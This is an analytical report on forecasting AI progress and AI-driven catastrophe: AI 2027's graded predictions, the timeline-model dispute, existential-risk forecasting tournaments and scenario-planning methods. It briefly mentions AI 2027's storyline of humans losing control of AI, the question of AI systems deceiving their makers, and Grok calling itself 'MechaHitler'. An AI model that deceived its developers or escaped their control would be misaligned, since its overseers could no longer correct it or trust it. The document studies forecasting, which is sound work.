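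The team members also disagreed with their own model. Eli Lifland, one of the writers and a highly ranked forecaster, had a median of 2030 for an AI that codes better than the best humans, compared with December 2028 in the model and March 2027 in the story. The team called the story's speed of progress during 2027 roughly its median guess but thought events could move up to five times faster or slower, so that year's events could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

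Some details in AI 2027 only make the story concrete. For example, it specifies the type of contract the US Defense Department uses to hire OpenBrain, but the writers admit in a footnote that they are "not at all confident" it is the most likely type. A wrong guess about the contract would not matter to the main argument.

### Jobs, protest and public opinion

AI 2027 mentions the public only briefly. In its scenario, AI has taken some jobs and created others by late 2026. Junior software engineers struggle, while people who can manage teams of AI systems "are making a killing". Several of its claims about 2026 are specific enough to compare with events.

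| In the story, during 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The stock market rises by 30% | The S&P 500 was up about 12% by 26 October |
| The job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil | Unclear |
| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Not yet graded in August |
| The public sees AI as a more important issue | No change by August in the survey the team had chosen |
| China begins to nationalise AI research | No sign of it by August |

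The S&P 500 would have to end the year at about 8,900 to match the story. The claim about junior engineers is harder to check because "turmoil" has no threshold. Flight reports an 11% rise in job advertisements for software engineers, which counts against a general collapse in hiring. But that figure doesn't separate junior engineers from experienced ones, and AI 2027 predicted very different outcomes for the two groups.

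AI 2027 dates the protest to late 2026, so the team's August review came too early to grade it. Public hostility to AI has shown up in other ways. State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, records that opposition to data centres became an issue in American election campaigns.

In its August review, AI Futures Project called public concern about AI its "biggest predictive error", but suspected that its choice of survey was partly to blame, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. That may be right, but the team would probably have counted a large rise in the same survey as a success.

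Public anger grows in the 2027 chapters without threatening public order. By July, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove. The White House offers job training and unemployment insurance, points to the booming stock market, and concentrates on beating China. The main storyline is about losing control of AI, and the public are mostly bystanders. A planner would learn little from it about how many people can lose their jobs before riots start.

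### Calculating the pace of progress

In February 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland published their first review, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. This figure measures speed, not the share of predictions that came true, so 50% would mean that the world was moving half as fast as the scenario predicted.

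The value of the leading AI company shows how this can work. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the story, the leader reaches $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI took until October, about six months, so on this measure the pace was roughly

2 months ÷ 6 months ≈ 0.33.

OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction of $18 billion a year, reaching about $20 billion. The team expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the forecasters it examined were also too optimistic about this test and too cautious about revenue.

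The overall figure depends on how the graders average the results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. To keep these from dominating, Kokotajlo and Lifland averaged within each category first and then across categories. As an invented example, suppose the seven computing predictions had a pace of 1 and the other eight, two in each of four categories, had a pace of 0.5. Averaging all 15 predictions gives 0.73, but averaging the five categories gives 0.6. In the real review, averaging individual predictions gave 75%.

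The team also had to decide what counted as its prediction. One measure was the length of coding task, in human working time, that AI can complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the team's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace on the graph the team had published, which contained an error.

Another measure, how much AI speeds up research, scored badly partly because the team revised its starting point. After the scenario came out, the research organisation METR ran a trial in which software developers took longer when they could use AI tools. The team lowered its estimate for early 2025, and its estimate for the end of the year was only about as high as its original estimate for the start. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project said that this arguably made the grade too harsh.

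In AI 2027, AI takes over coding around January 2027, 21 months after publication, and becomes superintelligent by December 2027, after 32 months. At 65% of that pace, these steps would take about 32 and 49 months, putting them in late 2027 and mid-2029. The team expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so its adjusted range was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

In August 2026, the team raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% as its working figure. It had also dropped older predictions, including the disappointing coding scores from mid-2025, and split its estimate of research speed-up into two. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the world had sped up by that much. A fair comparison would have required grading the same predictions both times.

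### Grading predictions made in words

Kokotajlo and Lifland annotated the story's descriptions passage by passage with comments such as "seems correct" and "broadly accurate", and concluded that most were on pace. They did not use scores or resolution criteria fixed in advance, and some of the successful predictions required little foresight. For example, they acknowledged that a long passage about how companies train AI systems to follow written rules was already true in April 2025.

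The graders also recorded failures. In AI 2027, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real gap between the top American companies looked more like zero to two months. AI 2027 also predicted that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a Google chatbot telling a user to die. xAI's chatbot Grok later called itself "MechaHitler", but the graders couldn't decide whether this counted because the prediction covered only behaviour that users had not encouraged.

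One reader complained that the team never defined "frequently" in its claim that companies would frequently update their models. Another, commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, objected that nobody can grade a claim that an AI system shares its makers' goals until something goes wrong. This is a serious gap, because the difference between the scenario's two endings depends on whether the AI shares those goals.

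The team published its spreadsheet, so outsiders can check the arithmetic. But the people who wrote the predictions also chose the measures and weights, and judged the doubtful cases. Their grading shows no obvious bias in their own favor, since they reported that progress was behind their predicted schedule and preferred the averaging method that gave the lower figure. An independent grader would still be more convincing, especially for the qualitative predictions.

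### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

The scenario's reputation comes partly from an earlier one. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of AI's near future. The AI Futures Project says the earlier scenario got many things wrong but was "surprisingly successful" overall. The group credits Kokotajlo with predicting AI systems that reason in written steps, gains from giving them more computing power while they answer, training runs costing $100 million, and sweeping American controls on chip exports.

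These are impressive predictions for 2021, and the last was political rather than technical. But the published assessments come mainly from people with a stake in the result. Alexander, who co-wrote the 2021 scenario's successor, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that the earlier scenario reads like a garbled but basically reasonable history. A full independent grading would list every claim, including those that failed, and compare the results with a simple forecast that existing trends would continue.

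There is also a selection effect. If many people write scenarios, readers will remember the one that turns out well, even if its author was partly lucky. The 2021 scenario is good evidence that Kokotajlo understood where language models were heading, but weaker evidence that he understood politics and public behaviour, which he also covered. For example, he expected propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into rival political territories. That prediction is closer to social breakdown than a forecast of the price of a training run, but it is much harder to grade.

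### The dispute over the timeline model

In June 2025 the forum writer titotal (2025), a computational physicist, criticized the calculations behind the scenario's dates at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Much of the criticism concerned the substantial weight the model gave to "superexponential" growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

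Suppose AI can handle one-hour tasks today, and the next doubling takes six months. If every doubling takes six months, ten of them take five years, and AI can then handle tasks of about 1,000 hours. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the same ten take only 39 months. Twenty doublings take 53 months, and the total never exceeds

6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months,

however many doublings there are. The curve reaches infinity after five years. An AI that started with tasks a thousand times shorter would need ten extra doublings but would reach the 1,000-hour mark only 14 months later. The choice of curve can therefore matter more to the predicted date than how capable AI is today.

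The critic, titotal, wanted a strong theoretical reason for such a curve, or a good match with past data, before anyone based decisions on it. Lifland updated the model that month, but titotal thought most of the objections still stood. The team replied that the model was imperfect but still the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it had let others find its faults.

Other commentators took positions in between. *The practical value of flawed models* defends using imperfect models, although its writer had found the curve suspicious enough to give it a probability of about zero. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the disagreement to how closely calculations must fit past data, and argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit.

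The critic seems to have been right on the narrower point about the curve. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project listed "huge weaknesses" in relying on task length, including that different views about superexponential growth lead to vastly different dates. It added two other methods, based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland also said his own 2030 median now looked better than the old model's December 2028.

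Three months later, the team thought it had been too cautious. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. They all now expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

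The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of this happening in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting. The new forecast relies heavily on one uncertain estimate, and its authors, who published it quickly, warned of possible errors. AI's effect on research speed had been one of the measures furthest behind schedule in August. If a grade can change that much in three months, a pace of 65% or 75% is only a rough guide to when the next steps will happen.

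### From coding scores to catastrophe

The early results are evidence about technology, because somebody who expected AI to stall in 2025 would have predicted much lower revenue and less useful coding tools. But a person who expects powerful AI to remain under human control would have made nearly the same predictions for 2025 as somebody who expects it to kill everyone, so the grades barely help to choose between those two views. The scenario's two endings also branch from the same story in autumn 2027, so no result so far can favour either one.

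Suppose a reader thought there was a 50% chance that AI would develop roughly as quickly as in the scenario, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it did. The probability of catastrophe by that path was then 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. After seeing the grades, she might raise the first figure to 80%, which would raise the result to 16%. The 20% should stay the same, because revenue and test scores provide almost no evidence about whether AI systems will deceive their makers or whether governments will respond in time.

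The largest political step AI 2027 predicted by mid-2026 was China's decision to bring its AI companies together under state direction, and the team graded that section as a miss. One miss doesn't show that the later political steps are wrong, but several of them depend on a similar race between governments.

Governments might also slow AI down. The team had never said clearly whether its forecasts allowed for this, and some members had assumed they didn't. In August 2026 it decided to make all its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as technically feasible. If governments or companies impose a long pause, the predicted dates could pass without showing whether the forecasts were right.

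## Forecasting tournaments on AI risk and how accurate they were

The *AI 2027* team graded its own work and never gave a probability of catastrophe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which includes Philip Tetlock, ran a large tournament on threats to humanity. Participants estimated the probability of catastrophe, and the organisers scored the forecasts. Some of the questions have since resolved, and the results on AI surprised both experts and superforecasters.

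### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Slightly more than half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The call for applicants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for explanations good enough to change other people's minds.

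The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people. Extinction included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives these median probabilities for AI as the cause:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
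| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters', and their probability of one by 2030 is 35 times as high. The two groups were much closer on nuclear war. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their figure for an AI catastrophe, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

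None of these figures is an estimate of AI-driven social breakdown, since governments could lose control of several large cities without anything like 800 million deaths. The definition also helps explain why 0.35% is so far below the 21.5% from the survey of 272 experts, who could count a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe.

Despite their disagreement, both groups put AI first when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Superforecasters ranked nuclear war above AI only in a question after the tournament, when they divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world that was spending nothing on any of these risks. A planner deciding where to spend a little more money may therefore not need to know which group is right.

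### Rewarding forecasts nobody can check yet

The organisers could score short-run questions in the usual way, but the longest forecasts would not resolve until 2100. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to pay or collect a prize, so a forecaster who cared only about the money would do best to put the probability of extinction at zero.

For dates after 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's answers. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the basic version. Organisers randomly divide accurate forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. If the other team is trying hard to find the truth, your best guess at its answer should be close to your best guess at the truth. But the teams could score well by agreeing beforehand to answer 1% to every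 question, so the rules have to make collusion and lazy guessing impractical.

The three researchers call this a silver standard, an imperfect substitute for checking forecasts against events. One obvious weakness is that both teams can make the same mistake. If the true risk is 10% and both teams believe it is 1%, they will predict each other perfectly and receive a perfect score.

In the 2022 tournament, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Their reciprocal scores depended on these predictions, so an extreme forecast of their own carried no direct penalty.

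The people who best predicted others' forecasts tended to give lower risks themselves. Among AI experts, the top fifth at this gave a median of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all the AI experts. This is weak evidence for the lower figure, because the top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters also outscored experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, and they were no better at predicting those of experts. Superforecasters belong to a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

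### Why months of argument changed so little

Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Extinction Tournament* explains the original hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to converge on good predictions, but they did not converge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and even though they were offered money for persuading others.

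Sceptics argued that killing everyone, including people in very remote places, would be extremely difficult, and that governments would keep AI away from critical systems. Others replied that AI might need to succeed only once, and that companies and governments would hand critical systems over to AI because it would run them more efficiently. No evidence available in 2022 could have settled either point.

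Disagreement about when powerful AI would arrive explains only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked some participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. The comparison is rough because the second question did not specify AI as the cause of extinction.

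Participants' forecasts should have converged over the four months if they had treated each good argument as evidence. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants instead looked for support for what they already believed, and did so more freely when a wrong forecast would not embarrass them for decades. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts only for the long run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

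The results also fit a more charitable explanation. Someone who sincerely believes that AI becomes dangerous only once it far exceeds human abilities would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

Commenters below the Institute's announcement also described practical obstacles. One participant recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another doubted that written comment threads could handle such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. A third commenter said that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

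The experts were not a random sample of their professions either. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and many people in that movement regard AI as a leading threat. A survey of ordinary AI researchers might have produced a smaller gap between the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

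### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
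| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school students. Superforecasters and experts had both thought this very unlikely. Across the four questions, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%.

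Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' on each of the four questions, then multiplying the results, gives a ratio of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. This assumes the four outcomes were independent, but all of them depended on AI improving faster than expected, so they are closer to a single test. Each outcome alone favours the experts by only between 2 and 4 to 1.

Climate experts, by contrast, expected too much progress. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both AI and climate experts expected faster progress in their own technology than superforecasters did, which made the experts more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

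Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

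The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. If ten events each have a 5% chance and none occurs, a forecaster who correctly gave each one 5% has a Brier score of 0.0025, while one who gave each 0% has a perfect score of 0.

The Institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the various risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. The AI experts' better forecasts on mathematics tests therefore do little to support their 3% estimate for extinction, just as the early successes of *AI 2027* do little to support either of its endings. The comparison used only 38 questions and could have missed a modest relationship, but nobody can yet use this record to choose between the two groups.

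The next questions resolve in 2030. One is about the share of people in richer countries who are working or looking for work, which is more closely related to social breakdown than a mathematics score is.

### The LEAP panel

The Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts about AI repeatedly. This lets researchers compare forecasts with results as they arrive and see whether the experts adjust. The Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Participants in the 2022 tournament also underestimated progress.

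LEAP's forecasts for AGI are still fairly cautious. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Under the survey's demanding definition, AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming the panel does agree by 2100, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

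The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 depends on a condition they considered 80% likely. Combining the two figures gives a chance of roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by then, so quoting 2050 without the condition overstates their forecast.

The superforecasters no longer seem to expect slower AI progress than the experts do. In 2022 they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, while experts gave 9%. The more recent forecasts are on a different question, so the comparison doesn't measure how much either group has changed its views.

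A forecaster who learns that AI is improving faster than she thought should expect more disruption to jobs, but she can learn little from AI test scores about how governments will respond.

### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

Very few researchers have waited long enough to check forecasts over decades. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, draws on predictions Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Participants estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, or that borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

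| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which change occurred within 25 years | 5 of 42 | 9 of 40 |
| Average Brier score of experts | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average Brier score of other participants | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Score for always giving the overall frequency of change | About 0.08 | About 0.13 |

Both groups beat the last row, a difficult standard because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known how often change would occur. Experts were more accurate than other participants on nuclear weapons. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring them, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for other participants. As forecasts reached further ahead, accuracy fell about two and a half times as fast on borders, where experts had no advantage, as on nuclear weapons.

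One possible reason is that a nuclear programme takes years and needs reactors or enrichment plants that specialists can watch, whereas a sudden war or a close vote may move a border. Forecasting AI-driven social breakdown would involve both kinds of problem, because specialists can follow spending on data centres much as they watch nuclear plants, but riots and failing governments are probably more like border changes.

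The samples were small. Only four of the 13 participants in 1988 were nuclear experts, and the 34 participants in 1997 included 11 experts on nuclear weapons and nine on borders. Participants spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero, which could mean anything from impossible to nearly 5%.

A finer scale can also change people's answers. According to a comment on the Institute's announcement, members of the public gave extinction a probability about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. An Institute employee thought the format would affect the tournament's participants less, but the Institute had not tested this.

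People also struggle to extend a risk over a longer period. If each five-year period carries an independent 10% chance of an event, the chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Most participants who started at 10% or more raised their estimates by less than this calculation requires, although the nuclear experts came closest. A minister who wants a 25-year estimate for social breakdown should ask for a five-year estimate too and check whether the two are consistent.

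The study's results on nuclear war are the most useful for thinking about an unprecedented event. In 1997, nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear attack in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and other participants put it at 13%. No such attack occurred, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues then recalculated the scores as though a nuclear war had broken out before 2007. That one event would have made the experts' average Brier score over the 10- and 25-year forecasts 0.85, worse than the other participants' 0.73.

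Brier scores also barely distinguish between two low forecasts of a disaster that happens. If AI caused a catastrophe by 2030, the superforecasters' median of 0.01% would score 0.9998 and the experts' 0.35% would score 0.993, although the experts had given the event 35 times the probability. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score instead, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what happened. The superforecasters would then score 9.2 and the experts 5.7, and anyone who had answered zero would receive an infinite penalty. This would give forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss a disaster, but the organisers would still have to wait for one to learn who was right.

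### From frequent questions to a first breakdown

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), similarly concludes that nobody had a record of resolved forecasts about AGI, because AGI had not arrived. A forecaster might be well calibrated on whether an AI system will pass a particular test next year but badly calibrated on when AI will match people at everything. There is also no evidence on how much weight to give AI researchers, who know the technology, relative to superforecasters, who know how to forecast. Language models drafted most of the review, and researchers directed, checked and revised it.

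Sarma and colleagues also describe how forecasts can change what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation that the number of components on a chip was growing at a steady rate. Chip companies then planned around it. Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies believed they would fall behind if they didn't keep up. Optimistic forecasts about AI can similarly attract money and staff, which speeds up progress.

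A forecast of social breakdown could help cause the breakdown or prevent it. If depositors believe that a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause it to. But a government that expects layoffs to lead to riots may prevent the riots by raising unemployment benefits. The forecaster's Brier score would then get worse because people listened to her, and anyone who judged her by that score would trust her less for having given a useful warning.

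A well-calibrated forecaster's estimate still deserves more weight than one from someone with no known record. But most of the questions behind such a record concern events with many precedents, such as elections or price changes, so the forecaster can look up how often similar things have happened, which isn't possible for AI-driven social breakdown.

A forecasting method can have a good record even if it could never predict a breakdown. In the 2022 tournament, individual experts and superforecasters were no more accurate than a rule that predicts no change. That rule always gives a first social breakdown a probability of zero, so its forecasts about breakdown will be correct until one happens.

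## Proposals to combine scenarios with probability estimates

A forecast can be scored on a specific question, such as next year's unemployment rate, but not on one as broad as whether public order will hold. Scenarios can address such broad questions, but readers can't tell how likely they are. Several researchers have tried to combine the two methods, while others think governments should prepare without first agreeing on probabilities.

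### Clusters of short-term questions

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, proposes adding probability estimates to ordinary scenario planning. Planners describe several very different futures and ask what early signs of each would appear in the next year or two. They turn these signs into a cluster of questions, and good forecasters estimate a probability for each one. As the probabilities change and the answers become known, the planners revise the scenarios and write new questions.

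Every question needs resolution criteria clear enough to pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer the question without asking for clarification.

Scoblic and Tetlock illustrate the method with four scenarios that RAND wrote for China in 2050, from "Triumphant" to "Imploding". To look for early signs of a triumphant China, they suggest asking whether it would control Itu Aba, a Taiwanese-held island, at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its global television network would overtake Voice of America in Africa.

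The answer to the first two was no. Taiwan kept the island, and China's economy grew by about 5% in 2023. But these results provide little evidence about 2050, since both answers could easily have been no even if China were on its way to triumph. Suppose the chance of China taking the island was 20% if it was on that path and 8% otherwise. The chance of a no was then 80% or 92%, so a no is only weak evidence against that path. A good question has an answer that is not nearly certain in advance and is much more likely in some scenarios than in others. Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman's *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a more detailed version of the method from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, therefore selects questions by the value of the information they would provide.

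American intelligence agencies began using lists of warning signs, such as large troop manoeuvres, in the early 1960s. Scoblic and Tetlock think question clusters improve on these lists in four ways. Precise wording leaves no room to argue about what counts as a large manoeuvre. Questions that could disprove a scenario make analysts less likely to see only the signs they expect. A varied set of questions keeps one misleading sign from having too much influence. Most important, a forecast can give a warning before any of the events happens.

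Someone still has to choose the right questions, though, and planners can't ask about a development whose importance they haven't noticed. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) points out that no journalist wrote about the 2012 paper on CRISPR, a gene-editing technique whose discoverers won a Nobel Prize eight years later.

### Three questions about AI unrest

Suppose a British official writes three scenarios for 2032. In "Adjustment", most people who lose jobs to AI find new ones. In "Grievance", many don't, and there are long strikes and large protests, but basic services keep running. In "Disorder", riots and sabotage repeatedly shut those services down. She might ask:

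1. Will the Office for National Statistics report a UK unemployment rate above 7% for any three-month period ending in 2027?
2. Will a petition on the UK Parliament's website with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in its title pass 500,000 signatures by 31 December 2027?
3. Will a UK court convict anyone of arson at a data centre by 30 June 2028?

The three questions cover the economy, politics and violence, so they are less likely to measure the same thing. Kalshi's contract on the Citrini scenario, by contrast, combines five conditions in a single yes-or-no question, and its price doesn't show which conditions traders expect to be met.

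To learn from the answers, the official needs Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a scenario after a sign has appeared:

P(scenario | sign) = P(sign | scenario) × P(scenario) / P(sign)

All the figures below are invented. The second column gives her starting probability for each scenario, and the third gives her estimate of the chance that unemployment passes 7% if that scenario is on its way.

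| Scenario | Before | Chance of a yes | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment | 60% | 10% | 21% | 75% |
| Grievance | 30% | 50% | 54% | 21% |
| Disorder | 10% | 70% | 25% | 4% |

The overall chance of a yes is (0.6 × 0.1) + (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 0.7) = 0.28. If unemployment does pass 7%, the probability of Disorder becomes

(0.7 × 0.1) / 0.28 = 0.25.

She can also revise her estimate before the question resolves. If forecasters raise the chance of a yes from 28% to 50%, and the news behind the change affects Disorder only through unemployment, the probability of Disorder rises to (0.5 × 25%) + (0.5 × 4%), or about 15%. This is the early warning that Scoblic and Tetlock value most.

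The result depends heavily on the third column. If the official had put the chance of high unemployment under Disorder at 30% instead of 70%, a yes would have raised the scenario's probability from 10% to only 12.5%. She has no record of past AI-driven breakdowns to help her choose between the two figures. The calculation also assumes that exactly one of the three scenarios will happen, so a real set of scenarios would need a fourth category for any other outcome.

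Tetlock and Scoblic (2021), in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, replied to six commentaries on their proposal. Several commentators doubted that it could work under deep uncertainty, where perhaps nobody can quantify the chances. That objection is strongest for the third column, because forecasters can build a track record on unemployment or petitions, but not on how strongly either one signals a breakdown.

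Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought negotiate "Bayesian reputational bets", in which each side commits in advance to how far a result should change its views. This stops either side from deciding afterwards that the result was irrelevant, but it doesn't make their estimates correct.

### A pilot with scenarios for 2025

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, tried a simplified version of the method in 2020. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes three scenarios for 2025. In the first, US-China tensions rise and the American AI industry booms. In the second, tensions fall and the industry booms. In the third, tensions rise and the industry declines.

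The researchers divided each scenario into trends, such as rising tensions, and chose statistics to measure each trend. About 1,000 people, mostly graduate students, had registered to forecast these statistics. The researchers compared the crowd's forecasts with projections from past data. For example, the crowd expected US-China trade of $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval, $156 billion, gave a "trend departure" of 0.9. The average for four measures of tension was 0.6, so the crowd expected tensions to rise faster than past data suggested.

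This counted against the second scenario, and weaker evidence on investment slightly favoured the first over the third. That judgement looks sound, since by 2025 tensions were high and the AI industry was booming. But the crowd was badly wrong about trade. The two countries traded more than $650 billion of goods in 2021, close to the projection of $647 billion. Trade had recovered without the two governments becoming friendlier, and in October 2022 the United States imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China. Trade was therefore a poor measure of tension, and a more accurate trade forecast would have pointed towards the wrong scenario.

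Page and colleagues did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. They thought that combining the trends into one score per scenario would magnify errors in how they had chosen and weighted those trends. The pilot shows that a small team can run most of the process, but one set of scenarios is too little evidence that the process improves decisions.

### Dark speculation

Scoblic and Tetlock's method helps planners choose between futures they have already imagined, while Carpenter and colleagues are more concerned with catastrophes nobody has imagined. In the process they call dark speculation, an agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group, working like insurance underwriters, estimates its probability and the losses it would cause. The agency combines these estimates with data on real events, publishes the result and starts another story.

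Carpenter and colleagues take as their model an exercise in which American insurers estimate their losses from a fictional radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, including property damage, lost business and medical costs for workers. They sketch a similar AI story, in which a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 passengers on the New York subway. They want such stories to include points where someone could have prevented the disaster, so that readers also learn where to intervene.

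The simplest version of their loss model comes from insurance. Total losses by time t are

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. Both the number of events and the size of each loss are random. If events happen λ times a year on average and the average loss is ξ, the expected loss is λ × ξ a year.

Suppose, with invented figures, that AI-driven attacks shut down a country's hospitals once every 50 years on average and cost £10 billion each time. The expected loss is 0.02 × £10 billion = £200 million a year. Smaller attacks that happen twice a year on average and cost £100 million each have the same expected loss. But if the cost per attack is fixed, annual losses from the rare attacks have a standard deviation of about £1.4 billion, ten times that of the frequent ones. A government can pay for the small attacks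 from its annual budget but needs a reserve for the large ones. Underwriters therefore estimate frequency and severity separately.

Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and underwriters apart so that the underwriters can be sceptical. People who have spent weeks on a story about a collapsing health system may come to believe it, and may also want it to look important. Separation reduces both problems, but the underwriters still have to read the story, which could raise their estimates as the Polish scenario did for the forecasters in Istanbul. In the model, separation helps if the underwriters correct the writers' exaggeration. If they are as alarmed as the writers, an analyst who ignores the story can make a more accurate estimate.

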